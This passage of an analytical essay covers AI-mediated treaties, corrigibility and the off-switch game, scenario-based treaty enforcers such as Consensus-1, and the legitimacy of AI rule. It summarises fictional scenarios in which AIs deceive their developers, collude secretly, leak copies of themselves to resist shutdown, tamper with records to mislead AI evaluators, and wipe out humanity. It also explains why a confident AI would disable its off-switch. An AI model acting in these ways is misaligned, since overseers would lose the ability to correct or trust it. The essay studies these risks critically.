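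The papers on LawZero's research page in late November included theory and experiments on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic account, gives 2027 as the target for the first working products. For now, then, the case for a goal-free AI is about a system that outsiders cannot test.

In September Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. LawZero is a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But in LawZero's (2026) announcement, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said his country needed advanced systems that "reflect our values and protect our interests". Ministers usually justify public spending this way, but a country in a fishing dispute with Canada would still want to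 know who chose the system's data and wrote its guardrail.

### An AI that lets people switch it off

An AI with goals may still be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction, replacement or shutdown without resisting. The difficulty is that an AI can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, which gives it a reason to resist. Stuart Russell summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when an AI would have a reason to leave its off-switch alone.

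In their game, a robot is built to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and the human knows which.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
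|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts at once** | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| **Switches itself off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Proposes and waits** | 10 | 0 | **6** |

Waiting is worth 4 points more than acting because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. When it is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8 and waiting 9. At 99%, the values are 9.8 and 9.9. Once the robot is certain, both are worth 10, so it has no reason to keep the switch.

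If the human sometimes makes mistakes, a confident robot has a reason to disable the switch. Suppose the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, at least one half, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so the robot defers only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 60% confident would defer to a supervisor who is wrong a third of the time, but a robot that is 99% confident would overrule one who is wrong 2% of the time.

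Sometimes a robot should overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the child switch it off. But a system that is confident and mistaken would apply the same reasoning to competent adults.

Later work has relaxed some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) again found that an AI will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

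That result is worrying for a long-serving coordinator. After watching states negotiate for twenty years, it might be very sure it knew what they wanted, while the officials supervising it would still make mistakes. Its designers could make it less confident than the evidence justifies. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes a system less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, and a treaty can have thousands of possible versions.

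### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution in January 2026 that describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The company considered training models to care only about following some outside authority, but decided against it, partly because a model that stopped following the authority would have no other values to restrain it. Anthropic therefore tries to give Claude values such as honesty and concern for others, but asks it to put a higher priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid correction or shutdown.

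The robot in the off-switch game defers because it calculates that deferring is worthwhile. Anthropic does not want Claude's acceptance of oversight to depend on such a calculation, so in principle Claude should accept oversight even when it is certain that it is right. The document can't establish whether training has produced that disposition.

The constitution compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people with opposing views without voicing their own. It says Claude should generally trust Anthropic's instructions most, then those of the businesses that build products with it, then those of their users, and it gives Anthropic's official processes the final say on safety. This arrangement is reasonable for a commercial product, but if Claude mediated between the United States and China, its overseer would be an American company. That company now has public shareholders,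 according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### Which principal should it obey?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work, but a coordinator always answers to at least two states. Suppose an action is worth 10 to state A and −10 to state B. If either state can switch the AI off alone, B will do so to stop the action, and a state caught cheating could stop its own punishment the same way. If both must agree to switch it off, A can keep it running while it harms B. Uncertainty about what the states want no longer helps, because even an AI with full information about their preferences may have no basis for choosing which state to obey.

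*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) studies an AI that has to help several people while it learns what each of them wants. The AI could ask them, but they may have reasons to lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s how hard it is to remove such reasons. Their theorem, as summarised in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2015), is that with at least three candidates, any voting rule that never rewards lying must make one voter a dictator.

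For example, suppose seven states are choosing between treaty drafts X, Y and Z, and the AI adopts the draft with the most votes. Three states like X best. Two like Y best, two like Z best, and all four put X last. If everyone is honest, X wins with three votes. If the two supporters of Z pretend to like Y best, Y wins with four, which they prefer to X.

Leung and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, under which honesty has to be the best strategy only for voters who hold certain simple beliefs about one another. Even then, a rule that treats all voters alike and meets a mild condition about respecting agreement must be close to picking a voter at random and adopting that voter's favourite. Such a lottery would be impartial, but few states would agree to settle a treaty that way.

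An AI that learns by watching what people do can make them lose more by lying. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, people first demonstrate their preferences by making their own choices and living with the results, and then the AI acts for all of them. Suppose one of the states that support Z gets 10 a year under Z, 6 under Y and nothing under X. If it pretends to prefer Y, it loses 4 for each year of the demonstration. If this changes the AI's choice from X to Y, the state gains 6 for each year of the final arrangement.

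If the demonstration lasts as long as the arrangement, pretending is the better strategy. Honesty is better only if the demonstration lasts more than one and a half times as long, so a ten-year treaty would need over fifteen years of demonstrations. The paper's own results are also mixed. With three people, three options and a plurality vote, demonstrating never creates an opportunity to manipulate that announcing would not, but some opportunities remain when the two periods are equally long. In one version, where people share control of the system, honesty is the best strategy over a long enough run.

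### When a forecast changes what happens

Scientist AI could give every party the same forecast and let them decide. This seems to avoid the question of whom to obey, but the forecast can influence the decision. If party A receives a forecast of a 70% chance that party B will break a ceasefire, A may rearm. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor's answers have effects, and expect it to forecast them. They claim only that the Predictor does not select its answers to produce those effects.

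That would be an advantage in a mediator. In Kydd's model, A ignores a mediator who wants only peace. A could rely on a Predictor that knew as much about B as the mediator does, provided A could check that the Predictor was honest. A could still rely on its answers with the guardrail in place, because the guardrail can withhold an answer but can't replace it with a false one. The guardrail would release an answer that B was tough, since that would prevent a war, so A could take silence to mean that B was weak.

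Whoever asks the questions would still have a lot of influence. If A asks how likely B is to cheat, and nobody asks the same about A, the forecasts may be accurate but one-sided. A could also ask which threat would frighten B most. The safety argument does not cover people who use honest answers to do harm, and Bengio himself warns that a safe method could be misused, as Infobae reports.

Publishing a forecast can also make it come true. Suppose two armies will both mobilise if the published chance of war is 50% or more. The real chance of war is 80% if they mobilise and 10% if they stay in their barracks. Forecasts of 10% and 80% would both be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the code around the Predictor chooses between such forecasts using explicit rules that people can audit, and it can favour the safer one.

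Both armies would presumably want the forecast of 10%. But suppose investors will build the region's main port wherever the system predicts it will be. A forecast of either A's harbour or B's would come true, and neither is safer than the other. Whoever wrote the rule for choosing between accurate forecasts would decide which country got the port. An audit would reveal the rule, but A and B would still have to agree on it.

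Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. If publishing a high risk of war led both sides to take precautions that prevented the war, while publishing a low risk led them to take none, there might be no accurate figure to publish. The code could then publish the forecast with the smallest error, or publish nothing.

### Competition from systems that act

Customers may prefer an AI that does the work to one that only predicts what would happen. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents in 2025 to create virtual employees. Bengio replied that people could have the benefits of AI without agents. But according to Infobae, he concedes that most leading companies still favour agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

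Selling guardrails would let LawZero work with those companies' agents instead of replacing them. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so LawZero would still have to keep up with those companies' AI. C$300 million is a lot of money for a non-profit, but it is far less than the US$852 billion that OpenAI was worth in March 2026, according to Patriquin. The comparison is inexact because a company's value is not its research budget.

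Competition should matter less for a mediator than for an office assistant. Two states choosing a mediator may care more about trust than speed, and they can agree to wait for its answers. But each government would probably also have its own, faster AI advisers, and might act on their advice before the mediator answered.

People can also turn a predictor into an agent by writing a program that queries it for the action that would best achieve some goal and then takes that action. Bengio and colleagues offer guarantees for the Predictor but leave the safety of agents built around it to other work. An AI that enforces a treaty, such as Consensus-1 in one published scenario, has to act, so someone has to give it a goal.

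## Consensus-1, an AI built to enforce a treaty

Consensus-1 is a fictional AI, far more capable than any human, that enforces a treaty between rival powers. Other AIs design it and give it its goal. It first appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. A different version appears in a scenario the group published in 2026.

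### A deal between two AIs

In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, an American company ignores signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. China's leading AI has different aims, but it and Agent-5 secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each then persuades its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm.

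In 2029 the two governments agree to stop. The AIs propose that one new system, Consensus-1, replace them both. They design it and its hardware together. Its official goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch America switch all its chips from Agent-5 to Consensus-1, and China makes a similar switch.

The switch is genuine, but Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it. It waits a long time to act against humans because this makes success more certain. Meanwhile, most diseases become curable, poverty ends and the world is more stable than ever, so most people conclude that the AI is on their side. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons.

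### A treaty with a hidden clause

The group returned to Consensus-1 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this scenario, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and joins forces with a Chinese model, Deep-2. A third model, Elara-3, stays loyal to the United States. When Washington orders Agent-4 to shut down, it leaks copies of itself online, and more than a dozen governments begin using it. By December 2027, Iranian drones have hit an American company's data centre, and Russia and China are threatening a nuclear response to further American progress in AI.

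Agent-4 and Deep-2 then offer Elara-3 a two-part settlement. The public part is an arms-control treaty that halts AI development. The hidden part divides the universe beyond Earth, giving 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, and 25% to Elara-3 to look after for the United States and its allies. The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both parts. Elara-3 reports all this to the White House, which accepts, but other governments hear only about the treaty.

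Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three quarters of space, much more than their strength would suggest, since a few weeks earlier they had put their chance of taking over at 10%. Suppose Elara-3 expected a 90% chance of winning everything in a war. If it valued space in proportion to its size, it would settle for 25% only if it thought the war itself was as bad as losing another 65%. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts the division because it hates death and destruction and avoids risk, and the other two exploit this. Consensus-1 could enforce the terms perfectly fairly, but they would still be the result of threats.

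In later decades, Consensus-1 serves as an "impartial arbiter" while the AIs take their shares. It is impartial only among the AIs that designed it, holding each to the agreed terms without favouring any, because they wrote those terms. It is not impartial towards the people it governs, most of whom were not parties to the terms. China signed the treaty, but Deep-2 had kept half of space for itself and nothing for China, whose government later falls.

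Consensus-1's aim of dividing up space is a personal agenda to everyone outside the secret, who never agreed to it. Its designers gave it this aim. A hidden clause wouldn't require a rebellious AI, either. The White House knew about this one, and a government whose engineers built a treaty enforcer could add a clause of its own.

### How plausible is the bargain?

These scenarios are examples, so they can show how a treaty might go wrong even when every inspection succeeds, but not how likely that is. The forecasters compare predicting such AIs to guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

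Steven, the main writer of the 2026 scenario, says he let the deal hold partly because that was easier to model than a world war. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one where it protected many nations, but ran into problems with both. He took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so its appearance in both scenarios isn't independent evidence. Kokotajlo found the sudden treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though he adds that similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

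In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the AIs could make such a bargain. A weaker AI would struggle to check whether a stronger one was cheating while they designed their successor. Merging their values might also be impossible in the time available, because a model's values are spread throughout its network and may be very hard to extract.

Gatlen suggests that the two AIs might prefer a lottery to a fight. Suppose a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10% chance of its Chinese rival winning. A lottery that deletes one of them could give Agent-5 an 80% chance of survival and its rival 20%, doubling both their chances. But each would need to know that the loser had been deleted, so the lottery needs a trusted enforcer too.

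The objection makes the AIs' plot less likely, but it also raises a problem for governments, because if a slightly weaker AI can't check a stronger one's work, human officials are even less likely to be able to.

### Checking which system is running

Rivals who agreed on a treaty AI would need to know that each of them was running it. In the 2026 scenario, factories make "treaty-compliant" chips that can run only Consensus-1. Such a chip could calculate a short code from any program it loads and run the program only if the code matches the agreed one. Inspectors would also have to check the chips, since a factory could secretly make some without this restriction.

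The scenario's AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough of these chips. Until then, governments rely on cruder measures, shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use them to train a new model. Later they fit large computer clusters with tamper-resistant "server verifiers", which let auditors confirm that no training is happening, so governments can reconnect the cables. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips and hope to keep them below 5% of the total.

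Replacing the old systems gradually can discourage cheating. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a country that breaks the agreement when the switch is 30% complete. It would have to fight the new AI on 30% of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival has. If both countries started with 100 units of computing power, and strength were proportional to it, the cheating country would have 70 units against 130. At 5% complete, it would have 95 against 105, so the treaty would be weakest in its first weeks. The new AI would defend the treaty only if its designers had actually built it to do so.

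Verification is also easier for some activities than for others. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) outlines workable ways to check international AI agreements and argues that early research could make them cheaper and less of a security risk. But he expects severe political difficulties over detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. Unlike a large data centre, a drone can be moved before inspectors arrive, and an army may not want a rival to examine its software. The most dangerous equipment would therefore be among the hardest for an enforcer like Consensus-1 to check.

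### Why a matching program can hide its aims

Even perfect verification would prove only that everyone was running the same system, not how that system would behave. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a modern AI's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. This process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the system will do in a new situation.

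Testing its behaviour may not help either. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that Consensus-1 contains a hidden clause about space, and it passes 1,000 tests of how it handles treaty violations on Earth. If a system with the clause would behave the same way in all these tests, the chance is still 50%. If such a system would reveal it in one test in a thousand on average, passing them all lowers the chance only to about 27%. The clause matters only when humans and AIs go to space, so it may not affect the system's behaviour before then.

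Officials could ask another AI to examine the system. In the 2026 scenario, the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 run hundreds of tests on each other over a week, including some that no human team could have designed. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious about Elara-3. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. China then asks its own AI to help interpret the published findings, without knowing that this AI is Agent-4's ally.

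That scenario is fictional, but the problem is real. An AI examiner helps only if people have a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on another AI they can't check. Human engineers could instead insist on designing the enforcer themselves, but Scher and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI a chosen goal.

### Plan A: regulators who watch each other

The AI Futures Project later proposed a treaty that would start without an AI enforcer. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, presents this recommendation as a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together so that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives around 2040 instead of 2030.

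Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the text, explains the arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and other methods, and expect to find 98.5% of them. Then they move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country's auditors can inspect the other's activities. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

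If a country had ten million chips, it could still hide 150,000 of them in the missing 1.5%. The plan's forecasters calculate that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That gives the two countries time, but it also sets a rough deadline for making AI safe.

Companies would continue to develop AI below a limit that both countries would raise together. hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary* that companies would also have to publish their algorithms. National regulators would enforce the rules on companies in their own countries, while foreign auditors, rival companies and independent researchers could look for violations.

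Plan A gives much less detail about what happens when the regulators disagree. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators think it is dangerous, but Chinese regulators don't. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and shout at each other, and both countries eventually ban the method. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published online, objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of power struggle with a procedure. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited critics to suggest a better structure.

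The final safeguard is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Each country could destroy the other's AI chips, but only by accepting the loss of its own. According to the critique, a country might use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Suppose the American and Chinese economies are the same size, but half of America's output depends on the chips and only a fifth of China's does. Destroying all the chips would leave America with 50% of its output and China with 80%. China might then threaten to destroy the chips during a trade dispute.

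Nuclear deterrence can rely on radar to detect missiles, but a dangerous AI project might be visible only as research results that experts interpret differently. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* adds that even when the evidence is clear, a regulator might not report it and a president might not act on it.

Inspection on this scale also gives governments a lot of power over their own citizens. According to the critique, the plan would let monitors read most of what passes through AI systems, and if every category of computing reached its limit, about 99.9% of capacity would have no guarantee that companies delete users' data. The author who replied said surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan could still work with more private computing. But a government could keep the part that monitors foreign military projects and quietly drop the privacy rules at home.

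In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the plan's own authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years, which is about 6% a year if the risk is constant. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

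### The MIRI draft: a council and a technical body

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence. Their draft agreement would stop countries from building a system like Consensus-1 until researchers knew how to build one safely, possibly for decades.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, but both countries could also investigate independently, so neither would have to rely solely on the technical body. The council could admit other powerful states, and the authors hope that nearly every country would eventually join the agreement.

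The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit, so the ban would cover training on a scale that companies already use.

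Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the illegal level, but only a week to reach the level that requires approval. The rule would therefore do more to prevent large secret projects than medium-sized ones. Better algorithms would get more out of each operation, so the draft also restricts some research.

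Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might replace some inspections. Countries that refused to cooperate would face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, expose secrets and delay useful technology, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. That is a much smaller commitment than letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

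### Who can veto, leave or repair it?

The three arrangements differ most in what people could do after discovering a mistake.

| | Consensus-1 in the 2026 scenario | Plan A before the handover to AI | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Veto** | No government, once it runs on most AI chips | Either leader, through bargaining or threats | Either founding member, while the council has only two and needs both to agree |
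| **Exit** | Nobody, in practice | Either country, at the risk of losing its chips | A state that can withstand sanctions and possible disruption |
| **Repair** | Whoever could replace most of the world's AI chips | Regulators and political leaders in both countries | The council and the technical body, for example by changing the training limits |

Consensus-1's designers trust it because it is the hardest to escape, but the same feature makes the hidden clause permanent for everyone else. Chips that run only Consensus-1 would not run even a corrected version unless the designers had provided a way to approve one.

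The two human-run plans are easier to change, so a new president could fix a bad rule or abandon a good one. Both plans also give the United States and China much more influence than anyone else. Plan A lets other countries observe and share the benefits, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" members. If the two powers agreed on terms that harmed a third country, that country would have little chance of blocking those terms, although it might be able to see what the two powers were doing.

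Plan A keeps humans in charge of enforcement only until around 2040. Once people are very certain that the AIs share their values, AIs would get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected and other leaders would continue to make ordinary policy. Alexander hopes researchers will by then be able to prove that an AI is aligned, or at least corrigible. He also thinks AIs serving different countries or people may settle conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". Unless humans could check the resulting agreements, they could not know whether these included a clause like the one in Consensus-1.

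## Rule by an AI and the argument from legitimacy

Consensus-1, the fictional treaty enforcer, ends up ruling the world on terms that most people never saw. Other writers have openly proposed giving one AI power over everyone, or have tried to work out how that might happen. They hope for a system with no hidden terms. But even an AI that treated everyone alike might have no right to rule them, and better engineering can't settle whether it has that right.

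### One decision-maker at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as the single decision-maker at the top of a world order, which could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A machine in this role wouldn't have to look like a government. It might enforce a few basic conditions, such as security, so quietly that people hardly noticed it.

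Any singleton could solve coordination problems that independent states may never solve. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a rush into space that uses up resources everyone could have shared, and a state that uses a technological lead to take everything for itself. A singleton could impose penalties like the one that stopped the race between A and B, even on the most powerful states.

Bostrom also warns that a bad singleton might last forever if its surveillance were good enough. When one state adopts ruinous policies, its people can emigrate, rivals can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to a more successful neighbour. None of this is possible under a singleton, because there are no independent states outside it.

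### An AI that pursues everyone's aims

Someone would have to give a ruling AI its goal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an alternative to simply using the builders' own goals. The AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this would give Fred box B, since he wants the diamond. The AI would reason the same way about much harder questions, including moral ones that Fred has never considered.

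Agreement here doesn't require a majority, since Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might cancel out a weak and confused one among 60%. For example, if each person in the smaller group counted seven times as much as each person in the larger one, the smaller group would outweigh the larger by 70 to 60. But someone has to decide that one wish is seven times as strong as another, and governments could argue about that just as A, B and C could argue about whether a hungry country's harvest should count five times.

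The proposal includes other precautions. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

This is a serious attempt to keep the builders' agenda out, but they still have to write the procedure that works out Fred's wishes. Yudkowsky warns that giving a procedure the right name doesn't make it work. A program could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and label the result Fred's volition.

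Yudkowsky also saw how politicians could abuse the idea. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. He treats this as a rule for humans, who predict one another badly and are too ready to run other people's lives, and thinks AIs call for different precautions. He may be too quick to separate the two cases, because Fred can't check the AI's calculation any better than he can check the politician's motives. Even if the AI is right that Fred will thank it in twenty years, he hasn't consented yet.

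### How one project could become a government

A world government might also arise without anyone proposing it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what could happen after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Its author holds the conclusions weakly and doesn't plan to continue the research.

The argument assumes that developers can align an AGI, so the project that builds it has to decide whom it obeys. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, at least when the written rules are unclear or need changing. If the AGI then quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then decide whether to hand power back.

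An AI project is more likely to end up governing the faster AI improves, the longer it keeps improving and the less the project depends on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to end up governing, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A government's project would face weaker checks, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until that government shared its model. A group of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to stop.

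Forethought nevertheless thinks the possibility of world government strengthens the case for such a group, because several governments could restrain one another. In its illustrative model, each leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would all have to take part, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But this assumes that the leaders act independently. If there were a 5% chance of a crisis that pushed all four towards autocracy together, the total risk would be over 5%, about thirty times higher.

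The group would consist of democracies, which would have to renegotiate their agreement after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries did not get far more power per person than large ones. The shares would be fixed because a country might otherwise gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Countries outside the group would get major benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, but Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power.

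Part of the argument for leaving countries out of the project is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies representation by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. That may be a fair point about the variety of moral views inside the project, but it gives the billions of people outside no reason to obey the project.

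Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Excluding people because they favor strong leaders, and then governing them without their vote, is somewhat inconsistent.

A reader commented that the note underestimated the problem. He argued that an AGI with a built-in ban on anything that would overthrow human rule would itself be in charge. He thought humans would keep control only if the AGI gave governments the means to prevent another AGI and then deleted itself.

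### The case for welcoming it

Some people would welcome rule by an AI. A strategic adviser to world leaders argued in The Jerusalem Post that impartiality is an AI leader's "most profound strength". He wrote that an AI would end lobbying, favouritism and nepotism, and could divide a state budget without favouring one sector over another. Edi Rama made much the same argument for Diella, Albania's virtual minister for procurement.

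The adviser also expects transparency, because people could trace every decision to its source data. But the data wouldn't be enough to explain a budget, because it wouldn't show why the AI put one goal ahead of another.

Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, is much less optimistic but reaches a similar conclusion. He belongs to the tradition of world federalism, whose supporters have campaigned for a democratic world government for more than a century. In his view, they have made no progress, while dangerous technologies have multiplied faster than the means to control them. He regards an AGI government as almost inevitable and calls it a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

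Straus thinks the result could be a totalitarian nightmare, a libertarian paradise or both. An AI that could spot one dangerous experiment in one laboratory might be able to leave everyone else alone. Humans would advise it but would not have an equal vote, because Straus thinks equal votes would be absurd between such unequal beings. He also doubts that programming would bind an AGI that could rewrite itself, so people would have to keep persuading it, roughly as courtiers do with a ruler.

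### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, known as republicanism, gives people a reason to object to rule by an AI even if the AI favours nobody, has no hidden aims and rarely makes a mistake.

Pettit argues that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their life at will. An enslaved person with a kind master has a better life and may never be beaten, but is still not free, because the master could order a beating tomorrow. They therefore have to watch the master's moods and stay in favour.

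Defenders of AI rule can reply that a human master might change his mind, but an AI with fixed aims would not. This reply is partly persuasive, because a power that nobody can misuse seems more like a law of nature than a master. But republicans also ask whether people control the power that governs them. If the AI's builders can change its aims, the builders are the masters. If nobody can change them, people live under decisions they can never revise, even if those decisions were wise at first.

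Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that Pettit asks for too much, because nobody can remove every possibility of domination and it would be undesirable to try. He also thinks the republican ideal combines three concerns that are clearer when kept separate: protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, equality in how people relate to one another, and a community's ability to shape the terms of its own life.

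Separating them shows what rule by the perfect AI would lack. The AI would protect people from wrongful interference, because it would hardly ever interfere wrongly. But it would still stand above everyone else, and it alone would shape the terms of their shared life. Lazar's version of the objection seems stronger than Pettit's here, because it doesn't depend on imagining that the AI might turn cruel.

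### Being right and being in charge

According to Lazar, anyone who holds power over others has to answer three questions: what they use it for, how they use it and who gave them the right. Perfect impartiality would help an AI answer the first two, because the AI would aim at good ends and treat like cases alike, but it would not give the AI the right to rule. In the lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar states that cost-benefit analysis is not enough to justify governing power. Lazar calls the right to rule "authority", though he notes that most political philosophers call it legitimacy.

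The philosopher David Estlund had already examined the claim that superior knowledge supplies this right. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument that Estlund wanted to resist:

- Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them.
- Some people are better than others at recognising the good ones.
- Giving those people power would lead to better decisions.
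- Therefore their rule would be more legitimate.

Estlund argues that even if some people do know best, it doesn't follow that they are entitled to rule. A doctor may know exactly what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to lock your fridge. Rulers need a justification that the people under them could reasonably accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are and may suspect them of undetected biases.

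Even an unbiased AI would face this problem, because people would have to know that it was unbiased. Suppose A's engineers had proved to their own satisfaction that the AI was impartial, but B couldn't follow the proof. B would have no better reason to accept the AI's rule than most governments had to accept Consensus-1, whose official goal also sounded fair.

Danaher uses "algocracy" for government that relies on algorithms to organise information and structure decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He therefore thinks algocracy threatens legitimacy even when the results are good, and even without a superintelligence.

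Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so that unrelated products sit side by side. This saves space, but workers can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. They understand its general purpose but not how it works, and he fears that something similar could happen to public decisions. Officials might keep the power to overrule a system without being able to tell when they should.

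He thinks that knowing an algorithm's general purpose isn't enough when the state can use force. If an algorithm selects people for a tax investigation, they need to know more than that it looks for likely tax evaders. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they don't need to examine every line of code.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disagrees that opacity is the basic fault. It argues that secrecy makes human government illegitimate because it leads rulers to violate duties they owe the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties. Standards designed for human rulers may therefore not apply to them. That might be right about the algorithm, but the people who put it in charge do have duties to the public, and they can't escape them by delegating their work.

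### The duty to explain

Lazar gives a different reason why secrecy matters. Suppose a town uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger tells you to pick up someone else's rubbish. The stranger may be a constable, but you have no way to find out, so the order gives you no reason to obey. The town has failed to give its constables authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

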